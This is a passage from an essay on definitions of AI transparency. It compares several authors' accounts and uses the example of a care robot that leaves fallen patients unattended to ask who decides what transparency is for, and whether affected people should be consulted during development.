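Despite the plural, this is close to a single definition, because the three conditions stay the same while the people, questions and settings change. The main addition is the possibility of action, and that condition may exclude too much. For example, a family might want to know how a relative came to lie on the floor all night even if the robot has since been scrapped. Murray-Rust and colleagues count it as action when people work out that they belong to a group that a system treats unfairly. If coming to terms with what happened also counts, the condition excludes very little.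 The proposal is conceptual, and they do not test whether citizens fare better under it.

Hayes and colleagues' general definition leaves open who decides what transparency is for. Aula and Erkkilä describe the meaning of transparency as the subject of a power struggle, in which citizens can appeal to democratic ideals to demand regulation and companies can appeal to open markets to resist it. The care robot's operator and a patient could both use the definition correctly and still disagree about whether the robot's savings are relevant. The operator might say that transparency is meant to let patients use the robot safely, which would make the savings irrelevant, while the patient might say that it is meant to help them decide whether to accept the robot at all, which would make the savings highly relevant.

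Hayes and colleagues tie relevance to the question the audience asks, which favours the patient. But a patient who believes that a nurse will come after any fall has no reason to ask about silent falls. Murray-Rust and colleagues would involve the people affected while the system is still being developed. They cite workshops in Finland where residents discussed what would make a public AI service trustworthy. The workshops led to guidelines calling for consent options and human review. If the operator had held such a meeting before version 2.3, a patient who could not call out might have asked what the robot would do after a silent fall.
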